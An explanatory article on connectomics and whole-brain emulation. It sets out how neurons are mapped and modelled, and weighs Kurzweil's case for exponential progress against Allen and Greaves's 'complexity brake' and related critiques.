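# Connectomics and whole-brain simulation: is progress exponential, or does the problem grow as it is studied?

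## What a connectome and a brain emulation are

Connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that maps the individual neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, or contact points, between them. The resulting map is called a connectome. Brain simulation is the related effort to run models of nervous systems on computers. Its most ambitious form, whole-brain emulation, would reproduce a brain's inner workings as well as its behaviour. Laboratories have finished connectomes for a millimetre-long worm and for the fruit fly, but they have mapped only small fragments of mouse and human brains.

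People disagree about how far beyond that the human brain is. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, forecast that exponential progress in scanning and computing would produce a working copy within decades. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied that the brain becomes harder to understand as researchers learn more about it, so the goal gets further away even as the tools improve.

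### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals and passes them on. Branching fibres called dendrites collect its input, and a long fibre called the axon carries its output. In some human neurons, the axon runs from the brain to the lower spine. The cell maintains a small voltage across its membrane. When input pushes that voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels down the axon at full size. Weaker input produces no spike. Since spikes are much alike, most of the information lies in when and how often the cell fires.

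At a synapse, the axon of one neuron meets another neuron across a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). An arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and moves the receiving cell's voltage towards the threshold (excitation) or away from it (inhibition). Some neurons connect directly through gap junctions, which are electrical contacts about 2 nanometres wide, and most neurons of the worm *C. elegans* probably signal with smoothly varying voltages rather than spikes.

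The size of synapses and axons determines which instruments can map them. Synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres across and the thinnest axons around 50, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). An ordinary light microscope blurs together anything closer than about 250 nanometres. Following every fibre requires voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres a side, which for decades only electron microscopes could provide.

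### From tissue to wiring diagram

Mapping at this resolution requires a dead brain. Technicians pump fixative through the tissue as the animal dies to preserve its structure. They then remove the brain and stain it with osmium or another heavy metal so that cell membranes stand out under an electron microscope.

Slicing comes next and can be combined with imaging in two main ways. In transmission microscopy, a machine cuts the block into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, collects them on a support and sends electrons through each one. In several forms of scanning microscopy, the instrument photographs the face of the block, shaves off a layer with a diamond knife or an ion beam, and repeats. The ion beam removes as little as 5 nanometres at a time, which gives finer resolution in depth, but the knife is faster over large areas. Either way, imaging a fruit fly's brain, which is smaller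 than a poppy seed, at a resolution of 10 nanometres produces about 40 trillion voxels, or 80 terabytes at two bytes each.

Software then has to align the images so that a fibre in one slice sits exactly over its continuation in the next. Sections stretch and tear, and misalignment is one of the main causes of later errors. Even rare errors add up, because one millimetre of axon passes through 50,000 slices, each 20 nanometres thick. If tracing went wrong at random only once in 50,000 slices on average, at most about 37 per cent of such axons would be traced from end to end without a mistake.

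Segmentation is the automatic tracing of neurons. Neural networks assign each voxel to a cell, producing a three-dimensional outline of every neuron in the volume. They make two kinds of errors. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, so the synapses beyond the break are no longer assigned to it. A merge joins two neurons into one and creates connections that do not exist in the animal.

Other networks detect the synapses and identify the sending and receiving cell at each one. The result is a directed graph, which lists the neurons and the number of synapses each makes onto every other. The graph is very sparse. In the fly, only about 0.01 per cent of possible pairs of neurons are in synaptic contact.

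Proofreading, the correction of segmentation errors, is still mostly human work. The automatic segmentation of the first complete adult fly brain contained millions of errors. Researchers from more than 50 laboratories and public volunteers spent an estimated 33 years of effort correcting them, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped*. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 66,000 hours, or a little under half an hour per neuron. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, gives a similar figure for the fly and 40 hours or more for a single complex mouse neuron.

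A "mapped" brain may therefore have been only imaged, imaged and segmented by software, or also proofread by people, and the differences are large. In the best-known sample of mouse cortex, one cubic millimetre, people had fully proofread only about 2 per cent of the neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

Electron microscopy shows the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry, such as which receptors sit in the membrane, and it often misses gap junctions. Expansion microscopy can supply these missing details. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water, typically 4 to 16 times in each direction, until a light microscope can resolve the fine structure. Fluorescent labels for particular proteins survive the process, so one image can show both wiring and molecules. Some groups also give each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, a barcode that software can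 use to match the two ends of a broken fibre.

### What an emulation needs besides the map

A connectome is a static map of a dead brain's wiring, and it is not enough by itself to determine what the brain did when it was alive. According to Schons's essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press), emulating a human brain would require the ability to reconstruct its wiring, record its activity, and use both to build a digital model.

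A simple model shows what each of them contributes. The point neuron has no spatial structure; it adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. In the common "leaky integrate-and-fire" version, its voltage V obeys

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + I

where V_rest is the voltage at rest, τ (tau) sets how quickly the cell returns to it, and I is the input, scaled to units of voltage. When V reaches the threshold, the model neuron fires and V resets. The input I is a sum over all the neurons that connect to this one, each of whose spikes counts with a weight w. The connectome shows which weights differ from zero and, through the number of synapses, suggests their relative size. It does not supply τ, the threshold, or the voltage change that one synapse produces.

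Those values have to come from recordings of living neurons. Electrodes detect single spikes with millisecond precision but record at most a few thousand cells at once. Calcium imaging, which uses a fluorescent sensor that brightens when a neuron is active, can cover most of a larval zebrafish's brain, but usually at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to separate the spikes of many neurons. Modellers fit the parameters to some of the recordings and check the model's predictions against the rest. Ideally the recordings and the connectome come from the same animal, which the laboratory records first and slices afterwards, but such datasets are extremely rare.

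Even good recordings may not determine the parameters, because quite different settings can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore emphasize perturbation, which means switching a chosen neuron on or off, often with light, and measuring how the others respond. Another check is to build an embodied model, in which the simulated brain receives input from a simulated body and moves it, and compare its movements with the animal's.

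### Simulation and emulation

Many writers use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, but Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish them, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, regardless of how the model produces them. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

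They give the example of a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model will learn the writer's style and opinions, and it may be convincing on subjects the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely produce a plausible but invented answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and further training on the same pages would not add any.

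The weak point of the definition is the phrase "at a chosen level". A network of point neurons with accurate wiring reproduces causes at the level of cells and spikes but ignores everything inside the cell, and whether that is enough is an open empirical question. Schons's demanding criteria include a verified wiring diagram, connections that grow and disappear, chemical signalling and a virtual body, and in October 2025 he judged that no existing model was biologically faithful. A model that met such criteria would still be only a candidate emulation, because its accuracy would have to be measured separately. The term "whole brain" is just as open to interpretation. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve it for models with at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons.

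Even a single author uses the term "brain simulation" inconsistently. Schons's guide calls language models successful simulations of the brain, whereas the Asimov Press essay says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's as a jet's does from a bird's. The label is therefore a poor guide to what a program achieves. Neuron count alone is also a poor guide, because a computer can run as many point neurons as a human brain contains even when their wiring is largely guesswork.

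### Five nervous systems compared

Most of the evidence comes from four animals, and the human brain is the distant goal. The counts and volumes below come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The factors are ratios of these figures, calculated with 70 million neurons for the mouse and the midpoint of each volume range.

| Animal | Neurons | Volume | Neurons, against the row above | Volume, against the row above |
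|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | – | – |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | × 330 | × 40 |
| Fruit fly (adult) | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | × 1.4 | × 0.5 |
| Mouse | 63–70 million | 420–460 mm³ | × 500 | × 11,000 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,000–1,400 cm³ | × 1,200 | × 2,700 |

Some of these entries depend on which parts of the animal are included. The worm's volume is for its whole body, because its neurons are spread from head to tail, so the factor of 40 compares a body with a brain. The fly's neuron count covers only the brain. A male fly has 166,700 neurons in its brain and nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

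A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain and 11,000 times the volume, so it has about 22 times as much tissue per neuron. Imaging time and storage grow with volume. Proofreading grows with the number of neurons and with the length and complexity of each, so neuron counts understate the work.

### How to test for exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it doubles in equal intervals of time. If it starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it is N₀ × 2^(t/T). Its logarithm is log N₀ + (t/T) × log 2, which increases linearly with t. Exponential growth is therefore a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same factor. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a curve that bends downwards means growth is slower than exponential.

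From any two points one can compute

doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln(end/start)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take invented numbers: the largest connectome has 1,000 neurons in 2000 and 64,000 in 2012. The ratio is 64, and 12 × 0.693 / 4.159 gives a doubling time of two years.

The formula gives a doubling time whether or not the growth was exponential. If the record in 2006 was 2,000 neurons, the doubling time was six years in the first half of the period and 1.2 years in the second, so a figure of two years is wrong for both halves. An advocate of rapid progress could use only the years after 2006, while a sceptic could use only the earlier ones, and both would have their arithmetic right. Connectomics is prone to this problem because there are few finished maps and they arrive in jumps, so a single project can determine the estimated growth rate.

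The choice of quantity to plot matters as much. Moving from a zebrafish larva to a fly raises the neuron count by 40 per cent and halves the volume, so the same step looks like progress if the chart shows neurons and decline if it shows volume. The largest piece of tissue imaged can be far larger than the largest one whose neurons have been proofread. Cost per neuron may fall steadily while the cost of the next brain rises, because the next brain is so much larger. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unfeasible at present to draw a precise historical trendline for reconstruction methods, because published results differ in computing power, image quality and the kind of neuron traced.

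A doubling time can also be used to estimate when a human brain will be within reach, which puts the dispute between Kurzweil and his critics in numbers. A human brain is about 19 doublings from a fly's by neuron count and 25 by volume. Assuming two years per doubling, that would take 38 or 50 years if the requirements stayed fixed. But if new findings about the brain doubled the data needed for each neuron every four years, half of the progress would go into meeting the new requirements, and the 38 years would become 76. If they doubled it every two years, the requirements would grow as fast as the progress and the gap would never close.

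## The case that progress is exponential

Kurzweil (2001) bases his forecast for the brain on a general claim about technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argues that technology evolves much as living things do, and speeds up because people use each generation of tools to build the next. A technology that becomes more cost-effective also attracts more money, which speeds it up further. He applies the law to all technology, but thinks it is easiest to measure in information fields such as computing, communications and DNA sequencing. He expects brain scanning to follow it too.

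Maximilian Schons, who wrote the Asimov Press essay, also expects a human emulation within decades, but he bases this on recent techniques, their cost, and whether someone pays to use them at scale, rather than on a general law. He could therefore be right about these techniques even if Kurzweil is wrong about technology in general.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's mathematical version concerns computers. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power:

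V = c₁ × W

dW/dt = c₂ × V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Because W grows in proportion to its size, its growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2 / (c₁c₂). Kurzweil then assumes that spending on computers also rises exponentially, which makes the doubling time shrink. As evidence, he plots the speed per dollar of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

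The result depends on the assumption that power is proportional to knowledge. If power rose only with the square root of knowledge, because engineers find the easy improvements first, knowledge would grow with the square of time and computing power would grow linearly. Kurzweil considers his assumption conservative, since independent innovations multiply one another's effects, and a century of data on computers supports him. No comparable record exists for knowledge of the brain. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake amounts to the claim that the returns to knowledge are much weaker in brain research.

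Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves forever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. He argues that exponential growth continues because a new method replaces the exhausted one. In computing, vacuum tubes replaced relays, transistors replaced tubes, and integrated circuits replaced single transistors. A slowdown in one method is therefore not evidence against the law unless a long time passes without a successor, which makes the law hard to refute in the short run.

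### From scans to working models

Kurzweil begins by estimating the computing power of a human brain. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations a second. He adds that an error of several orders of magnitude would move his predicted dates by only a few years. If computing power per dollar doubles annually, an estimate that is 1,000 times too low delays the date by ten years, because ten doublings multiply by 1,024. On this view, discovering that neurons are far more complicated than expected delays simulation by a fixed number of years. The reasoning fails only if such discoveries keep raising the estimate about as fast as computing power grows.

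Powerful hardware is useless without the right software, which Kurzweil proposes to take from the brain. He distinguishes between scanning brains to understand them and scanning one person's brain to copy it. To understand brains, researchers work out the methods each region uses and need not record every connection. To copy a particular person's brain, as whole-brain emulation of that person requires, they need vastly more data, including the location, connections and chemical contents of all its parts.

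Both projects need better scanners. Kurzweil describes slicing a frozen brain, imaging a living one from outside, and eventually sending robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries to record neurons up close. In a talk covered by AuntMinnie's *Future to bring nanobots, expanded intelligence*, he said the resolution of non-invasive brain scanning was doubling about every year, but conceded that MRI and CT scanners still could not show individual elements.

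How soon scanners could trace every fibre in a brain depends on which measure of resolution doubles. The mailing-list message *Re: trends in brain imaging* quotes a magazine article from 2000 that says resolution "per unit volume" doubles every 12 months. The message adds that its writer had seen no detailed analysis behind the claim. A typical hospital MRI scan has voxels about a millimetre wide, but tracing every fibre takes voxels of about 10 nanometres, 100,000 times narrower. If the width halves every year, scanners will reach that size in 17 years. If the number of voxels in a given volume doubles every year, they will need 50 years, because halving the width multiplies the number of voxels by eight. The same article says scanning speed doubles every 26 months. If speed means voxels per second, the time needed to scan a given piece of brain would double about every 22 months.

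Kurzweil (2005) devotes a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* to reverse-engineering the brain, and the book charts scanner resolution on a logarithmic axis. The chart's source note, *Resolution of Noninvasive Brain Scanning*, lists an economic study of CT scanners, the head of the company Neuromed, and a paper on imaging the human head in a strong magnetic field. None of these concerns the electron microscopes that produced the worm and fly connectomes. The chart is therefore evidence about hospital scanners, and extending its trend to connectomics requires either the general law or separate data.

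Kurzweil next argues that models follow the data with little delay. His main example is a model of the human auditory system by the engineer Lloyd Watts. It has five parallel pathways, reproduces the intermediate signals at each stage, and runs in real time, locating and identifying sounds with many of the properties of human hearing. The model succeeds at the level of processing stages, though not of individual cells. Watts also relied on neurobiological studies of particular types of neuron, so the model does not show that a scan alone is enough to build one.

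In another example, researchers in San Diego connected electronic neurons to living ones from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network settled into stable patterns as an all-biological network does. Kurzweil notes that engineers had gone from replicating single neurons to tens, hundreds and then thousands, and he expects the numbers to keep growing. By the time of *The Singularity*, his talk for the website Edge, he was claiming that detailed models of several dozen brain regions existed, and he called it conservative to expect a complete map and a model of every region within 30 years.

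### Why early progress can look like failure

People usually estimate how long a project will take from its recent pace, which Kurzweil calls the "intuitive linear" view. His favourite counterexample is the Human Genome Project. Critics calculated from the sequencing speeds of the time that the work would take thousands of years, but it finished slightly ahead of its 15-year schedule.

An idealised example shows how the critics could be so wrong. Suppose a 15-year project doubles its output every year. At the first year's pace, the whole job would take about 33,000 years. After seven years the team has completed 0.4 per cent, and at that year's pace the remainder would take another 510 years, but the team finishes in eight more. If growth in connectomics really is exponential, anyone who calls the field a failure because it has covered a minute part of the human brain is making the same mistake.

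The precedent is limited, however, because nobody knows how much there is to understand about a brain. The geneticists knew that the genome had about three billion base pairs (the chemical letters of DNA), so they could say at any time what fraction they had done. Imaging a brain has a known total too, since its volume fixes the number of voxels. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), P. Z. Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, complains that Kurzweil gives no measure of how much scientists know, how much they need to know, or how fast they are closing the gap. Without a rate and an endpoint, calling progress exponential does not support any date. Myers points out that a penny in the bank also grows exponentially and will not be worth a million dollars in 20 years. It would have to double every nine months to reach that amount.

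### The genome as a limit on the brain's design

Allen and Greaves published their criticism in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought scientists were unlikely to understand the brain in detail by 2045. Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that they had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of his book. He argued against the complexity brake on the grounds that the genome limits how much design information a brain contains, and that much of the brain repeats a few patterns.

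He had been making the genome argument for a decade. The version that circulated in 2010 goes as follows:

- The human genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so carries 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Kurzweil rounds this up to 800 million.
- Removing repetition compresses it to about 50 million bytes.
- About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or a million lines of computer code at 25 bytes a line.

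His figures vary from about 100 million bytes for the brain's initial design, in the 2001 essay, to 23 million for the useful part of the genome, in *One Half an Argument*, his reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. The compression is the least secure step. One sequence, called Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times in the genome, but mutation has made the copies differ, and lossless compression has to record the differences.

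The argument holds despite this uncertainty because describing the brain's wiring would take far more information than the genome contains. On Kurzweil's numbers, a brain has 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of what connects to what would fill some 460 trillion bytes. That is about 18 million times the 25 million bytes in his estimate, and 600,000 times the whole uncompressed genome. The genome is therefore too small to hold such a list, so the connections have to come from rules that cells apply repeatedly, from chance, or from experience.

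Kurzweil's argument relies mainly on repetition in the brain's structure. In his answer to Myers, he describes the cerebellum, a region involved in skilled movement, as one module of four neuron types repeated about ten billion times. He says the cortex repeats a more complicated pattern-recognition module about a billion times. If he is right, researchers who understood one module and how it varies would understand a large part of the brain without having to study each neuron separately.

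### Myers's objection and Kurzweil's answer

Myers had attacked this calculation in August 2010 in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, which argues that the genome does not contain the brain's design. In his account, the genome holds a set of molecular tools and the conditions under which cells use them. The brain takes shape during development, as billions of cells respond to their neighbours and surroundings, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions. He compares the genome to data and development to the program that uses the data. Deriving a brain from the 25 million bytes would therefore require simulating all of development first.

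Myers's example is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that he estimates would take about 12 bytes on Kurzweil's accounting. Its role depends on a pathway of other proteins, and biologists discovered that role by altering one protein and measuring the effects on the rest, not by reading the sequence. Myers also said that scientists could not yet predict how a protein folds. Software can now do this well for many proteins, but a protein's shape does not reveal everything it does in a developing brain.

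Kurzweil replied that Myers had mistaken his purpose. He expected researchers to learn the brain's principles by studying brains, and was not proposing to build one from its genome. He had mentioned the genome to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He had not overlooked development, since his earlier reply to Lanier described the genome as specifying processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves.

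In his second post, Myers concedes the point about method but not the one about complexity. He argues that the information in a seed can't be treated as an upper limit on a process that keeps adding more. Counting the transistors in an Intel chip doesn't reveal the size of the programs that run on it, and a program that perfectly emulates the chip does not come with the video game *Halo: Reach*. He accepts that the cortex repeats similar elements but insists that each pyramidal neuron (the main excitatory cell of the cortex) differs from every other in shape and connections, and that the differences matter.

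Kurzweil has the stronger argument on the narrow question, but it needs a correction. The shortest complete description of a newborn's brain can be no longer than the combined descriptions of everything that produced it. Kurzweil counts only the genome, but the fertilised egg, the laws of chemistry, signals from the womb and the accidents of development also contribute. His count may be close enough for his purpose if the accidents make no difference to how the brain works. The comparison with software is also weaker for inborn abilities, since a newly emerged fly can walk without needing a program installed.

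However, a system with a short description can still take a long time to work out. A few lines of code can generate endless digits of pi, but a person who saw only the digits might never find the code. Biologists similarly see the brain and have to infer the rules that produce it. Kurzweil's dates depend on how long this takes, which the size of the genome does not limit.

The genome argument is even less useful for copying an individual brain. Kurzweil himself estimates that experience makes the brain more than ten million times as complex as its initial design, and that a full scan would take up thousands of trillions of bytes. An emulation of one person has to include all of that information. The argument therefore supports only the hope of understanding how brains work in general.

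### The engineering version

When Schons first heard people discuss brain emulation seriously, in 2023, he thought the idea absurd, largely because a Wellcome Trust report that year had estimated that proofreading alone would cost billions of dollars for a mouse connectome. In the Asimov Press essay, he explains that three developments changed his mind. Expansion microscopy can now enlarge tissue about twenty times. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, has developed protein barcodes that show up as a distinct colour in each neuron. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. He now thinks $100 million would pay for a mouse connectome.

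The main advantage of these claims over Kurzweil's version is that each concerns a particular bottleneck, so a laboratory can test it without settling anything about the history of technology. But the forecast is limited to what the techniques can do. The $100 million is a projection, not the price of a finished map, and it excludes the recordings and modelling that an emulation also needs. For the human brain, he too relies on "other trendlines" and expects further breakthroughs that he cannot yet name.

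Kurzweil and Schons differ most over funding. In Kurzweil's law, funding is part of the feedback, because investors put more money into a technology as it improves, which makes it improve faster. Schons treats funding and organisation as conditions that somebody has to meet. By his count, only a few hundred researchers work on emulation, scattered among academic laboratories. He wants the whole sequence, from tissue to model, to be run as an industrial process, and he says that mouse and human emulations will take enormous investment. The Human Genome Project fits his account at least as well as Kurzweil's, since it had a defined goal, a dedicated budget and rapidly improving machines.

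### What each version predicts

| | Kurzweil's general law | Schons's engineering version |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Doubling times for scanning stay constant or shorten, even when one method replaces another | Progress comes from particular techniques, so it can jump or stall |
| Money | Improving technologies attract the funds they need | Large brains stay out of reach unless someone funds an industrial effort |
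| Instruments | Scanners eventually show individual connections inside living brains | Light microscopes, expanded tissue and barcodes make large maps of dead brains affordable |
| Models | A working model of each region appears soon after the data | Emulations of simple animals such as the fruit fly or larval fish could arrive within years |
| Complexity | Brain regions turn out to repeat a few simple designs | Mapping costs per neuron fall whether or not the designs are simple |

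Some of these predictions are weak tests because they have no deadline. The cost of a proofread neuron is a better test, because laboratories can measure it every year and both men expect it to fall. If it kept halving at a steady rate through a decade of flat budgets, the funded programme Schons insists on would look unnecessary. If it stayed level until a large programme began and then dropped, the engineering account would explain the drop better than a general law.

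## The case that complexity grows with knowledge

Kurzweil expects surprises about the brain to delay its emulation by a few years at most, because the tools improve so fast. Allen and Greaves think the surprises will keep coming. Their complexity brake is one step in the longer argument of their MIT Technology Review article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*.

### The argument, premise by premise

Allen and Greaves begin with computers, pointing out that Kurzweil's law describes past rates of progress and that nothing guarantees the trend will continue. Even if hardware keeps improving, they argue, running today's software faster will not produce a mind, so somebody has to write better software. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post on the exchange, reprints a passage in which they say that writing it requires a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers have barely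 begun to acquire.

Their next premise is that such understanding does not grow exponentially. In extracts from the article on the page *Existential risk from AI*, they describe brain research as slow laboratory work interrupted by unpredictable insights. Sometimes a new theory makes scientists re-examine what they thought was settled. According to AI Impacts, their examples include long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a synapse through use), the arrangement of the cortex in columns, and the brain's ability to rewire itself.

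An older case supports them. In the late nineteenth century, after the discovery of the simple reflex arc in the spinal cord, physiologists began to explain the whole brain as a collection of reflexes. According to *From the Reflex Machine to the Changeable Brain*, the theory was compelling at the time because it explained everything with one mechanism, but in hindsight it was an oversimplification. Anyone estimating then how much remained to learn about the brain would probably have guessed far too low.

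Kurzweil replied by comparing research to a gas. Nobody can predict where a single molecule will go, yet the gas as a whole follows precise laws. He thinks individual research projects are likewise unpredictable while the overall trend is smooth. But gases behave so regularly because they contain an enormous number of molecules. The analogy therefore fits computing, which has thousands of competing products, better than connectomics, which has a few large projects.

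The last premise is the complexity brake. In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves write that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more neural variation they find, and that "the more we learn, the more we realize there is to know". Each round of discovery requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, and scientists must revise their earlier ones. Allen and Greaves accept that this increase must end eventually, because the brain is finite and obeys physical laws, but they do not expect it to end in the foreseeable future. Kurzweil's objection, based on the size of the genome, covers only the brain's inherited design. The genome does not encode the strengths of synapses, as a book excerpt in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter notes.

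The argument lacks numbers. AI Impacts notes that without comparable measures of what brain science has achieved and how fast, it is hard to know whether slow progress toward a distant goal will miss a particular date. Myers had made much the same complaint about Kurzweil. Scientists could find more variation every year and still get closer to their goal, provided their knowledge grew faster than the list of things left to learn.

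### Koch's attempt to quantify the brake

Allen also funded an institute that was charting the neurons of the visual cortex and their connections. Its chief science officer, Christof Koch, published a numerical argument in *Science* that resembles the complexity brake. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar explains it in *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*, published in Scientific American. Koch used the Bell number, which counts the ways of sorting n different objects into groups. Three objects can be grouped in five ways: all together, all separate, or as one of three pairs with the third object left over. Ten objects can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

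Koch then estimated how long researchers would need to work through the interactions among n components if their speed improved in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. For 2 million components, Jogalekar's figure for the neurons of the visual cortex, the estimate was on the order of 10 million years.

This exaggerates the problem for anyone who wants to copy a brain. A simulation only has to update the connections that exist, not examine every conceivable grouping of neurons. Those connections are sparse, so the computing work grows roughly in proportion to the number of synapses. For those who want to understand the brain, Koch suggested doing what engineers do with large circuits, which is to group the parts into modules and then consider only how the modules interact. Dividing ten components into two modules of five cuts the number of groupings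 from 115,975 to 106 (52 inside each module, plus two for the modules themselves). Jogalekar thinks this is more attainable than calculating every interaction, but he warns that the brain's modules may be hard to define and may change from moment to moment.

### Whether copying requires understanding

The main reply to Allen and Greaves is that simulating a system does not require understanding it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues that a detailed enough scan is sufficient. He believes the resolution of brain scanners is growing exponentially, and he expects simulated human brains this century unless experts have underestimated the necessary detail by many orders of magnitude. He answers the objection that a scan captures the brain's state and not its activity by saying that functional MRI is advancing too. But functional MRI tracks blood flow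 over seconds, in voxels that each contain many thousands of neurons, so it is far from recording spikes.

Allen and Greaves had anticipated the reply. In a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they say that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how everything functions together. They are right about diagrams, since a drawing does not give the stiffness of a feather or the force of a muscle. But a modeller who measured those properties for every part, and also modelled the air, could compute the flight without first working out why that shape of wing produces lift. Besides the diagram, the simulation therefore needs data on how the parts behave, which is much less than a theory of the whole bird.

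In his answer to Allen, Kurzweil denied ever proposing to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information. Unlike Cannon, he therefore accepted that understanding is necessary, and disputed only how long it would take to achieve.

Nine months earlier, the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks brain emulation is feasible, and the technology writer Timothy B. Lee had a fuller debate about copying. In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes Lee's central claim that one computer can emulate another only because people designed them. The designers' specification lists the details that matter, so an emulator can ignore everything else, such as the heat of the chip, but nobody has such a specification for the brain.

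Hanson answered that any signal processor, living or manufactured, depends on only a small fraction of its physical properties. Copying it requires identifying those properties and measuring how each part turns its inputs into outputs. As evidence, he cited the artificial ears that 200,000 people then had, which work well enough for most purposes without reproducing the physics of a natural ear.

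In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee took this as a concession, because finding out which properties matter is a way of understanding the brain. Engineers made artificial ears by working from what the device had to do, not by scanning natural ears. They had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, but they have no such knowledge of the brain. An essay in The New Atlantis adds that whole-brain emulation presupposes a layer in the brain above which the material makes no difference. A simple computer has such a layer because its design separates the program from the material, so it works equally well with magnetic symbols or with patches of colour on a paper tape.

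Lee is right that copying a brain takes some understanding, but it takes less than Allen and Greaves assume. Modellers must know how each kind of neuron and synapse responds to its inputs, but they don't need to know how billions of them produce a sentence or a memory. They can learn what they need from experiments in which they leave a feature out of the model, compare its predictions with recordings from living tissue, and restore the feature if the predictions are worse.

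The complexity brake can still operate at this lower level if the list of necessary features keeps growing. Late additions may also be expensive. If receptor types turn out to matter, a laboratory could not read them off an existing electron-microscope map and might have to prepare and scan another brain.

This difficulty arises only when the aim is to copy a brain. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) argues that evolution tends to produce complex designs even where simple ones would work almost as well, so the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be difficult to build. An aeroplane likewise doesn't need feathers, but anyone copying a particular bird must first find out which of its complications can be left out.

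Lee had two further objections, both weaker. In his first essay, which Futurismic (2011) quotes, he warned that small inaccuracies in the model neurons would compound, as they do in long-range weather forecasts. Joshua Grass, a reader who commented on Lee's second essay, pointed out that simulating a brain is different from predicting it. A copy could drift away from the original and still function normally, just as a person who wakes up five minutes late might have a different but normal life. Similarly, a weather model that gets the date of a storm wrong still produces realistic storms. Errors that all push in the same direction are more dangerous, because a slight excess of excitation at every synapse could tip the whole network into a seizure.

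The other objection was that knowing all the parts of a system does not make the whole computable. Lee's example was protein folding. He thought even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. Software has since proved him wrong, but it learned from known structures instead of simulating the physics of folding step by step, so its success supports his doubts about brute-force simulation.

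### Fast maps and slow knowledge of function

Kurzweil could be right about mapping the brain, and Allen and Greaves about how it functions. The Spanish science news service Agencia SINC takes this intermediate position in *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable* ("The connectome advances, but the brain remains an unfathomable system"). It reports that as the map of the brain grows, so does the evidence that understanding how it works takes much more than drawing it.

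Brain mapping and the study of brain function will probably advance at different speeds. Mapping repeats the same operations on more tissue, so a better microscope or tracing program speeds up later projects. Studying function requires experiments on living animals, and what a laboratory learns about one type of neuron may not apply to another.

Physics may also limit the recordings. In *The limits of neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, Mark Humphries imagines that explaining behaviour requires recording a large fraction of the neurons in a human brain while stimulating another large fraction, and that only light could do both precisely enough. That much light would scatter in the tissue and blur the signal. It would also heat the neurons and change their firing, and getting lenses to the deeper regions would damage the brain. Connectomics avoids these problems because it works on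 dead tissue.

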